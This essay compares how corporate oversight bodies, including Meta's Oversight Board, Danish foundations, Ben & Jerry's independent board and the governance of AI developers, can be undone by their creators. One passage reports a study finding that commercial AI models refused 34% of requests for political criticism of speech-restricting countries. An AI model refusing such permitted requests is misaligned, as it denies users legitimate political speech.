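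The most serious dispute began on 7 January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* explains that Meta would now act on many kinds of rule-breaking post only if a user complained.

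The board at first welcomed a new approach to fact-checking, but by April it was much more critical. It said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not disclosed whether it had checked their effects on human rights (The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*). That month it also ordered Meta to remove three posts supporting anti-immigrant riots in Britain, but let Meta leave up two videos criticising transgender people. The board could decide how some of Meta's rules applied to particular posts, but it couldn't bring back the fact-checkers.

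Zuckerberg originally justified the board by arguing that Facebook shouldn't make so many important decisions about speech on its own, but in January 2025 he made one of the most important of those decisions without the board. Its charter gave it no vote on the policy, so he didn't have to abolish the board, replace its members or disobey a ruling. The relocation critique fits this case poorly, because Meta had never delegated the decision and so had nothing to take back.

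Meta did later ask the board for advice on introducing Community Notes in other countries. In September 2026, as Meta prepared a test in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026). By then Meta had already made the basic choice, and the board could mainly influence how carefully it was extended.

### AI and the limits of the board's remit

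The board's work has moved towards AI, but mostly towards AI-generated posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to take down a fake video of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. That month the board also called Meta's rules on such videos "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise reports about AI content (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

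The board's remit has widened a little. For the first time, Meta asked it to review how the company permanently disables accounts, and in June 2026 the board found "serious questions" about due process (MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026)).

The board has also started to examine AI models, though it has no power over them. In July it published a study of ten commercial models from six providers. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect speech better. Anyone with access to the models could have done this study, and none of the six providers has to respond to it. In October the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires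 Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Working for an AI developer could bring the board money that doesn't come from Meta. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* summarises Engadget's finding that the board had taken formal steps towards working with other companies, but that Meta had so far declined to go ahead. The trust's stated purpose already covers decisions about content on "one or more online platforms", not only Meta's. But the trustees need Meta's consent to set up another company, and the board needs it to change the charter. Platformer described one option in which the board would break with Meta and the trust would then create a new body to serve other platforms. Meta may become more willing to agree as it looks for a way to stop paying, but the board can't set the terms of leaving by itself.

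Secure funding has protected the board's existence for a limited time, while Meta still controls which subjects the board may decide. The board can order Meta to remove a deepfake, but it can't stop Meta from releasing a model that makes deepfakes easier to produce. An AI developer could copy the trust, the fixed terms and the published reasons, and add a binding vote on releases. Meta's good record of obeying rulings would be a poor guide to whether the developer would obey that vote, because restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a model could cost a developer billions of dollars.

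## What older companies show: foundation owners and Ben & Jerry's independent board

Meta's Oversight Board has been taking cases for only six years, and most AI companies' oversight bodies are younger. Some older companies have had similar arrangements for much longer. A foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s, and in 2000 the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got a board that could refuse its owner's wishes on certain subjects.

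### Giving the shares away

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit organisation that owns a business. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, describes this combination of philanthropy and business as common in Northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. Carlsberg's founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up a foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. Another foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

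The founder writes a charter stating the foundation's purpose, appoints its first board and transfers the company's shares to the foundation. The founder then can't take the shares back, and the founder's children can't inherit or sell them. The foundation has no owners who could demand dividends, and its directors usually choose their own successors. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, explain that nobody can dissolve a foundation while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt.

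They treat this kind of ownership as a commitment device. Employees are more loyal if they expect secure jobs in return, but once they have put in the effort, the company could raise its profits by laying them off. An owner who can't profit personally from the company has less reason to break that understanding.

The foundation's directors may themselves be tempted, for example, to spend its money on something the founder never intended. Danish law therefore puts these foundations under the supervision of a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, much as an American attorney general oversees charities. The agency must approve any change of purpose. If its approval weren't required, directors who choose their own successors could rewrite the purpose to suit themselves.

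A supervised foundation can still change its rules. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation dropped its requirement to own most of the brewer's shares. It then had to hold a majority of the votes but only a quarter of the capital, so Carlsberg could sell new shares the following year to help pay for a large acquisition.

### Survival, profits and patience

The evidence mostly suggests that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others, even though nobody at the top gets rich from good results and no outsider can buy the company and replace poor managers. Among the earlier studies Thomsen lists, one found that Danish foundation-owned companies performed as well as those owned by families or investors, another found similar results in Germany, and a third found no difference in risk-adjusted share returns. Other research found that foundation-owned companies had similar accounting profits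 to listed companies owned by investors, but took less risk and grew more slowly.

Thomsen and colleagues found in Danish data that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owner. Thomsen said in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. Low turnover of managers is harder to interpret than survival, because it could mean that foundations give managers time to achieve results or that they are slow to dismiss bad ones.

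In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann of Yale and Steen Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned companies with one another. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how far a company's structure puts the foundation's directors in the position of outside owners judging its profits, instead of managers running it. Companies with more distance performed better. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But the study measured economic performance, and the OpenAI Foundation may have to accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

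Selection could explain much of the difference in survival. Founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, and a founder who wants the company to last forever was probably cautious to begin with. Suppose half of all new companies are sturdy, with a 1% chance of failing each year, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance. After 30 years, about 95% of the survivors are sturdy. If founders give only 30-year-old companies to foundations, and the foundations do nothing to help them survive, 78% of those companies will last another 20 years, compared with 47% of new companies. Comparing companies of the same age would correct for this bias, but not for differences in the founders' characters.

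Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the project, which their article had left out. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, but the funders had an interest in them.

More basically, these studies rarely show a foundation giving up large profits for its mission. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures while staying financially competitive. That is encouraging, but a company can improve such scores while still selling its best product. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that foundation-controlled companies mostly avoid the conflict between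 mission and investors that is built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch has a mission-driven owner but no outside investors, while Novo Nordisk has outside investors but a foundation whose mission fits their interests well.

Novo Nordisk's recent history supports this. In October 2025 its foundation, which has about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, wanted more extensive changes to the company's board than the directors did. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair the following month. The foundation clearly had effective power, but used it to make the company respond faster to its competitors.

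### The contract that came with Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's had a much sharper conflict. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made political campaigning part of its business. In April 2000 its board accepted an offer of $43.60 a share from the consumer goods company Unilever, worth $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). The shareholders took cash and kept no stake that would let them hold Unilever to its promises, so the merger agreement had to provide that protection.

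It created a board with a majority of independent directors, who would choose their own successors. The board got "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the directors' side, quotes the main terms. The board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing its ingredients, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark. The owner could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked in writing. The brief also quotes a Unilever lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

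At the time of the sale, Food Online (2000) reported that two members of the board could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. This looks stronger than the enforcement rights in most AI companies' arrangements. But the merger agreement, attached to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), provided that the company's by-laws would apply only until they were lawfully changed. Unilever, as the sole shareholder, was well placed to change them.

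For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. By the directors' account, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. These results were useful, and Unilever could tolerate the expense.

### The disputes since 2021

In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and her colleagues announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The Israeli licensee refused to exclude the settlements, so ending sales there meant not renewing its licence. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Some of that loss had other causes, such as Unilever's failed bid in early 2022 for GSK's consumer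 health business, but tolerating the board had plainly become much more expensive for Unilever.

Unilever left the board in place, but in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the licensee, who could then keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, and Unilever answered that "the deal has already closed" (Fortune (2022)). A settlement in December left the ice cream on sale in Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

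The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza, and later added an allegation that it had blocked a post about Donald Trump's inauguration. In March 2025 Unilever told them it intended to replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave them four days to respond, although the merger agreement required consultation in good faith. The directors' brief alleges that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, had earlier told Stever to "fix your board" or be fired. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

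On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Within ten days Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit disqualified three directors, including Mittal, who had joined in 2008. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The companies said they were lawfully applying governance rules, while the departing directors called it a purge, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

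On 21 August 2026, New York federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the company's charitable foundation sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed settlement payments.

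Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. The new directors have worked on subjects such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), so they may well take the mission seriously. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

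| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| The board can block changes to products, marketing and licences | It did so for years, by the directors' account, but Unilever sold the Israeli business without its consent |
| The owner consults the board before replacing the chief executive | The directors say they got four days; Unilever says he resigned |
| The owner removes independent directors only at their colleagues' request | Magnum disqualified directors under new rules; the court has not decided whether this broke the agreement |
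| Independent directors choose their successors | The company named three in August 2026, and Cohen disputes the process |
| The owner funds the foundation | It paid more than $68 million over 24 years, then withheld money |
| Two directors can sue at Unilever's expense | The court ruled that the independent directors cannot sue for the company |

A right held by two particular directors doesn't automatically belong to the others, so the last row need not be a contradiction. But it shows how much depends on who has standing. The written protection against removal was strong, but Magnum didn't need to repeal it, because it could change the eligibility rules and treat a director as disqualified rather than removed.

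As of 1 December 2026, the rest of the lawsuit was continuing. The foundation said it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called that account a "mischaracterization". Ben & Jerry's sales had grown by 9% so far that year (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Some customers may have left, but too few for the lost sales to make undoing the board look expensive.

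Fried and Reiter blame the directors more than the owner. They argue that the directors harmed investors and defeated their own aim, since the boycott led to permanent sales by the Israeli licensee. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. They are right that an unaccountable board can misjudge what its mission requires. Magnum made a related case in September, alleging that Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation. But even if Mittal deserved to go, the new rules also ended other directors' service and left the board with no independent members for months.

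### A donor, a buyer and a founder in control

Jacobsen's heirs could not take back the brewery because they didn't own it. Undoing the arrangement would have required the foundation's directors and the state to agree, and neither would have become rich by agreeing. But Jacobsen himself gave up little day-to-day control, because he ran the brewery until he died. Since the gift took effect only then, his case doesn't show whether a donor would obey the foundation he created.

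Unilever was in a weaker position than a founder in one way, because it had signed a contract with people who didn't trust it. But it owned all of the company, so it controlled the money, the managers and the by-laws. The independent directors had a veto over certain decisions but no shares. Once their veto became expensive, Unilever and then Magnum used their rights as owners to get around it. The relocation critique fits this case well, although getting around the veto took more than 20 years and several lawsuits. A contract can make an oversight body much harder to undo and still not protect it in the hardest case.

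Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of general votes. They have kept more power than Jacobsen's heirs had, but less than Unilever kept, because the founders can't rewrite the trust's rights by themselves. Their pledges to give away most of their wealth restrain them much less than giving away votes would.

### Companies that need outside capital

Needing outside money doesn't automatically end a foundation's control. Suppose a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and everybody else's carry one. If the foundation owns a fraction *a* of the company, its share of the votes is

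10*a* ÷ (10*a* + 1 − *a*)

This is more than half whenever *a* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the foundation could sell nine tenths of the company and still choose its directors.

The difficulty is persuading investors to buy on those terms repeatedly. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg pay for most of their growth out of profits, so unhappy shareholders can sell their shares but can't easily cut off the company's funding. A developer that spends far more on computers than it earns has to return to investors every year or two, and each time they can ask for a weaker oversight body. The low debt and slower growth of foundation-owned companies seem like strengths in brewing, but they might leave an AI developer too far behind to have any influence.

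Drugmakers are a better comparison for AI companies than brewers, because a drug can injure many people and a delay can cost billions of dollars. But regulators make every drug company run trials before selling a product, so a careful company isn't the only one that has to wait. AI developers have no equivalent requirement, and Fried and Reiter share Anthropic's worry that less careful rivals would take the business a careful company gives up.

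## Which features and outside groups make a body hard to undo

The Carlsberg Foundation is 150 years old, while Google's ethics council lasted nine days. The difference comes partly from the rules that protected each body and partly from who else could object to its removal. A creator can abolish a body, rewrite its rules, replace its members or ignore it, and most protective rules make only one or two of these harder.

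### What each feature protects against

If a body's members choose their own successors, the company that created it can't simply appoint friendlier people. Anthropic's trustees have this right, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors formally had it. A company can still invent new eligibility rules, as Magnum did, or make members want to leave. The best evidence that this protection is limited comes from OpenAI's 2023 crisis. No outsider could remove the directors, but most of those who had dismissed Altman left the board within two weeks.

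The length of members' terms has mixed effects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, may not have time to become loyal to management. But research on foundation-owned companies finds that they do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and trustees who serve only briefly may never feel that way.

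The power of Anthropic's trust creates another weakness. Because the trust elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. That committee can object to the trust's choice of designated director, which sends the decision to an employee vote.

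A body is better protected against abolition and changes to its founding rules if those steps require an outsider's consent. Danish foundations are the best evidence, since their directors can't change the foundation's purpose without the state's approval. But a consent requirement doesn't protect the body from new members or neglect, and the outsider can be persuaded to agree to changes. Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

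A body that can block decisions is harder to ignore than one that can only advise. Meta obeys its Oversight Board's rulings on posts, whereas Axon announced its school drones despite its advisers' objections. But a company can get around a veto by acting before the body decides, as Microsoft did with its test in India, or by deciding that the matter falls outside the body's authority. A veto also gives the company a stronger reason to look for ways around it.

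A veto is stronger if someone can sue when the company ignores it. The attorneys general could do this for OpenAI's nonprofit, but a judge ruled that Ben & Jerry's independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf. Whoever has standing also needs a reason to sue, and Anthropic's shareholders have little reason to sue trustees for being too lax. Even a lawsuit may come too late, because a company can release a model long before a court hears the case.

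Money that the creator can't take back prevents it from cutting off the body's funding, at least until the money runs out. Meta can't withdraw what it put in its irrevocable trust, but it can choose not to add more. Information is harder to secure because it comes from the company's own staff. OpenAI's old directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, and a larger budget would not have helped unless it paid for people with access to the models. Anthropic's trust appointed Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell to the company's board, where they now make up the safety and risk committee. That role gives them a clear reason to ask about test results, although neither is an AI specialist.

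Publishing the rules doesn't by itself stop a company from undoing an oversight body, but it helps outsiders notice if the company does. For example, when Anthropic's charter began to circulate in 2024, critics could check some of its voting thresholds, but gaps remained. As loops notes, earlier versions of the charter required special approval for certain matters listed in a secret agreement.

Advance notice protects against surprise and gives opponents time to organise or sue. It applies only to listed decisions, and California's list leaves out changes to the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

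| Feature | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Meta's Oversight Board | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Trustees choose trustees | Directors choose directors | Trustees picked by Meta appoint the board's candidates | Independent directors on paper; the company in 2026 |
| Changing the rules | 85% of ordinary shareholders once founders' control ends; less clear before | California must agree to end its memorandum | The trustees, the board and Meta must agree | The owner controlled the by-laws |
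| Power | Elects most directors | Can halt a release | Can decide on particular posts | Could block products, marketing and licences |
| Enforcement in court | The company and larger long-term shareholders | Attorneys general | Nobody, for its rulings | Independent directors can't sue for the company |
| Money, staff and information | Can request information, with exceptions | A 26% stake; the company supplies staff and services | Funding through 2028; can request information | The owner controlled them |
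| Published documents | Charter public; trust agreement long kept private | Memorandum public; committee's contract private | Charter, trust deed and rulings public | Merger agreement public |
| Advance notice | Certain major actions, not ordinary releases | 21 days to California for certain changes | Meta didn't consult it on its 2025 policy changes | Consultation before replacing the chief executive |

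Companies have rarely needed to change a founding document to escape an oversight body. OpenAI's directors left by agreement, Google neglected DeepMind's ethics board, Axon ignored its advisers, and Unilever sold the business its board was arguing about. OpenAI's December 2024 plan was the main attempt to remove a body's control through formal restructuring, and outsiders stopped the central part of it. A designer who has already secured the charter should therefore next address how members leave and what happens if the company ignores them.

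### Employees and investors

An outside group can protect an oversight body only if it would gain from the body's survival, can see when the company breaks the rules, and can punish the company for it. Employees are well placed to do the last two, because they know about a skipped test months before anyone else and a developer can't work without them. It is less clear whether they would gain from the body's survival.

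Suppose an engineer owns $3 million of the company's shares and expects a six-month delay to reduce their value by 10%. Supporting the delay costs this engineer $300,000, while the whole world shares the benefit of a safer release. An engineer who earned only a salary would lose nothing directly, and might prefer a cautious employer because it is less likely to collapse.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large shareholdings, who want growth as much as ordinary shareholders do but can also stop the company from functioning. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, and during the crisis outside investors considered marking their shares down to zero. Fear of unemployment didn't restrain the staff, because other companies were eager to hire them.

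The chapter's account of OpenAI's crisis is explicitly speculative, and money was not everyone's motive. Still, when employees own shares, it is dangerous to assume they will defend an expensive delay. Anthropic's Class E shares carry no economic rights, but most of the people who vote them presumably own other shares that do.

One remedy is to tie part of employees' pay to safety. A researcher might receive 1,000 shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals, but only 600 if it has a serious accident. But someone has to judge the result, and research on executive pay has found that companies set environmental and social targets that executives nearly always reach. According to the chapter, an outside referee like Anthropic's trust would be the most trustworthy judge. A three-year bonus also does little to discourage harm that appears after ten years, and a rival can offer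 the same researcher shares with no conditions.

Another remedy in the chapter is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has borrowed $5 billion on these terms, leaving its shareholders with $95 billion. If it abolishes its oversight body, the lenders receive 10% of the company instead of repayment. The existing shareholders then have $90 billion, $5 billion less than before. Such debt raises the cost of undoing a body unusually directly, and it gives the lenders a reason to watch for a breach. But few investors will accept low interest for the sake of a mission, and AI developers need enormous sums.

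Ordinary investors can watch a listed company closely, but seldom gain from a body that restricts its profits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed social commitments even when many shareholders care about them. If a buyer offers 10% above the market price and plans to scrap the safety committee, a shareholder with $10,000 invested would gain $1,000 by selling. The shareholder might be willing to pay $5,000 to prevent the resulting harm, but has perhaps a one in a million chance of deciding whether the takeover succeeds, so preventing the harm counts for only half a cent in the decision to sell. Other shareholders face the same incentive, so they all sell.

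Anthropic's founders can block such a takeover as long as they hold 50.1% of the general votes, and investors seem willing to accept this. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any vote, and still expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale on the same day. We can't tell whether investors value the trust or merely tolerate it to own shares in a fast-growing company.

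Suppliers may have more influence than their votes give them. Zinner notes that five of the seven companies in the private sale already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $70.7 billion due within a year. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic obeyed the trust's directors when they delayed a model, it might miss such a target and lose money it had counted on.

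Zinner cautions that having such contractual rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The company can also afford to disappoint a funder for six months. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which together with the money raised would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times.

### Customers, insurers and the press

Business customers want reliable models, but they also want the newest ones, and most would struggle to tell a strong safety committee from a powerless one. They also have a poor record of protecting oversight bodies. OpenAI said it lost no customers during its crisis, and Ben & Jerry's sales grew while its owner was dismantling its board. A bank or government department that buys a lot of AI could protect a body better through a contract that lets it cancel if the developer abolishes the body or releases a model over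 its veto. The developer would then lose revenue immediately, without each customer having to notice and organise a protest.

Insurers assess a risk before covering it and can charge more if they find problems. They gain from fewer claims, so they have a reason to want a good oversight body. But an insurer's losses are capped at the limit of its policy, which weakens its incentive to prevent larger ones. If a delay reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, the public gains $1 billion on average, while an insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion gains only $10 million. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as data leaks, than to catastrophes. An insurer could also exclude a catastrophic risk from the policy, which would do nothing to strengthen the oversight body.

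Journalists gain from revealing a conflict whether or not the body survives. They can reach a large audience within hours, and the publicity after Axon's advisers resigned helped make it harder for the company to ignore them. But journalists depend on leaks, filings and people willing to talk, and the press didn't report that xAI had given up its public benefit status until more than a year later. Resignations with a clear explanation help reporters most, since nine members leaving over armed drones in schools is a much easier story to tell than a change to an eligibility rule.

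### Officials, laws and auditors

State attorneys general can demand documents and go to court, so they can put pressure on a company in ways most other groups can't. They gain politically from looking tough on a dangerous company, but not directly from a particular committee's survival. They protect an oversight body best where charity law gives them a continuing duty, as it does with OpenAI's Foundation.

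When no charity controls a company, legislators can make part of its private promises legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following the framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

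New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

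| Measure | What it mainly protects | Protection for an oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The published framework, truthful statements and employees who report dangers | Indirect, if the framework gives the body a role |
| New York's RAISE Act | The published framework and prompt incident reports | Indirect, in the same way |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent checks, from 2028 | Indirect, if auditors examine the body's work |
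| White House Accord | Voluntary promises of safety teams, auditors and board review | None that a court would enforce |

None of these measures gives trustees or committee members a right to keep their positions, but the indirect protection could still be useful. California requires a company's framework to cover the internal governance that implements it. If a company writes in its framework that its safety committee must approve every major release, it can't lawfully skip the committee unless it first deletes that commitment, and it must publish a reason for the deletion. The law therefore protects the committee much better against being quietly ignored than against the company openly rewriting the rules.

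SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every three months. This could give directors information that the chief executive would prefer to keep from them. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law doesn't require the company to share the reports with them. An employee who complained only that managers were filling a committee with friends might not be protected.

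The fines are small compared with what a company could gain from a violation. California and New York both allow up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.05% of the $2 billion that a six-month delay might cost a large developer. The laws therefore depend on companies not wanting to be caught breaking the law, and on reports and investigations producing evidence for other lawsuits.

Auditors can see far more than the press, but the company usually pays them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on it. Under the White House Accord, developers choose the auditors themselves. American law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing by making a committee of independent directors, not management, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. AI developers could let their oversight bodies hire the auditors. The body would get expert information that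 didn't come through management, and the auditor would have a client who wanted to hear bad news.

Several scholars think that these supports should become the main defence. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that legal systems usually meet catastrophic risks with extraordinary controls, like those on nuclear proliferation, and that good corporate governance can help only during a transition. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports Tallarita's view that governments face a "historic task". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that people who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the lasting importance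 of outside regulation and warns against letting corporations undermine it (Strine, 2025).

This seems right about the hardest cases, because a law that applies to every developer removes the excuse that rivals will carry on if one company stops. But companies may make the most dangerous decisions during the transition, and existing laws mostly require them to describe their own precautions. Legislators may also feel less urgency if companies can point to impressive boards. An oversight body that helps postpone a binding law could do more harm than good, even if it works well inside its company.

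### The case against a body nobody can undo

Critics usually worry that members of an oversight body will do too little under pressure from founders, investors and employees. Fried and Reiter argue that members who answer to nobody may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, where the directors nearly destroyed the company and some of the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left to start competitors.

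Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because of the shareholders' failsafe, which they call a "kill switch". They expect the threat of dismissal to discourage trustees from overreaching. But the threat also discourages trustees from justified delays, because a shareholder who loses $50 billion from a delay has the same motive to dismiss them whether or not the model was dangerous.

The failures at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's are weak evidence against permanence, because both boards lost even though Fried and Reiter call them "fully-insulated". Much of the damage came from a fight between directors with strong formal powers and opponents who could get around those powers. A body that really couldn't be undone might have caused less damage, because its opponents would have seen no point in fighting, or more, because nobody could have corrected its mistakes, and we can't tell which from either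 case.

An oversight body will make mistakes over a long enough period. Suppose it issues 100 vetoes, of which 80 are justified and 20 are mistaken. With no exit, all 100 stand. If the creator can override the body freely and always wants to, none stand. Suppose instead that an independent reviewer can overturn vetoes, and catches three quarters of the mistaken ones but wrongly overturns a tenth of the justified ones. Then 72 justified vetoes and five mistaken ones remain. This exit is valuable because the reviewer can distinguish mistaken vetoes from justified ones, regardless of how easy or difficult it is to leave.

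Delayed amendments are meant to do something similar without a reviewer. A company might let its shareholders change the body's powers by a two-thirds vote that takes effect 18 months later. A founder couldn't use such a vote to release a model this summer, but the company could still get rid of a bad oversight body. Anthropic has planned a related delay for its board. Once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Someone who won control of every vote would then need two annual elections to replace a majority of the seven directors. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, and it would protect bad directors just as well as good ones.

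A creator can get around a delay by starting early. Founders who expect a conflict in 2029 could propose the change in 2027, when few people are paying attention. The delay also has to cover replacing members and cutting funds, or the creator can weaken the body in those ways instead.

Voting thresholds that rise over time suit a new body whose faults nobody knows yet. For example, shareholders might need 60% of the votes to change it in its first two years, 75% in the next three and 85% after that. Anthropic's trust followed this principle. The arrangement is weakest in the early period, when a creator who already regrets it can still end it easily. Raising the thresholds on fixed dates is safer than tying the increases to an event the company can influence.

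Giving public reasons is the least burdensome of these middle courses. The body explains each veto, and the company explains any attempt to override or change the body. Outsiders can then compare the explanation with what happens next. If a company says it is removing a committee because its work is duplicated elsewhere, then releases a blocked model a week later, people will conclude that it removed the committee to release the model. Some details would have to stay secret, since a full account of a dangerous ability might help people misuse it. Publishing reasons also won't stop anyone who is willing to be criticised, so it works best combined with a delay that gives customers, employees and officials time to react.

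### Checking an invented company

Larkfield, an imaginary AI developer, has a five-member safety council that can block releases. The council has voted three to two to delay a model for six months, which would cost the founders $2 billion. If Larkfield had only publicly promised to delay such models, breaking that promise would have cost $400 million in lost trust.

| Way of undoing the council | What stands in the way | Cost to the founders |
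|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | 80% of shareholders' votes and about nine months | $3 billion |
| Rewrite its rules | The charter needs the same vote, but the chief executive alone defines which models the council reviews | $150 million |
| Replace its members | Two terms end next month, and the chief executive picks the successors | $50 million |
| Ignore it | Members can sue, and large customers can cancel their contracts | $2.5 billion |

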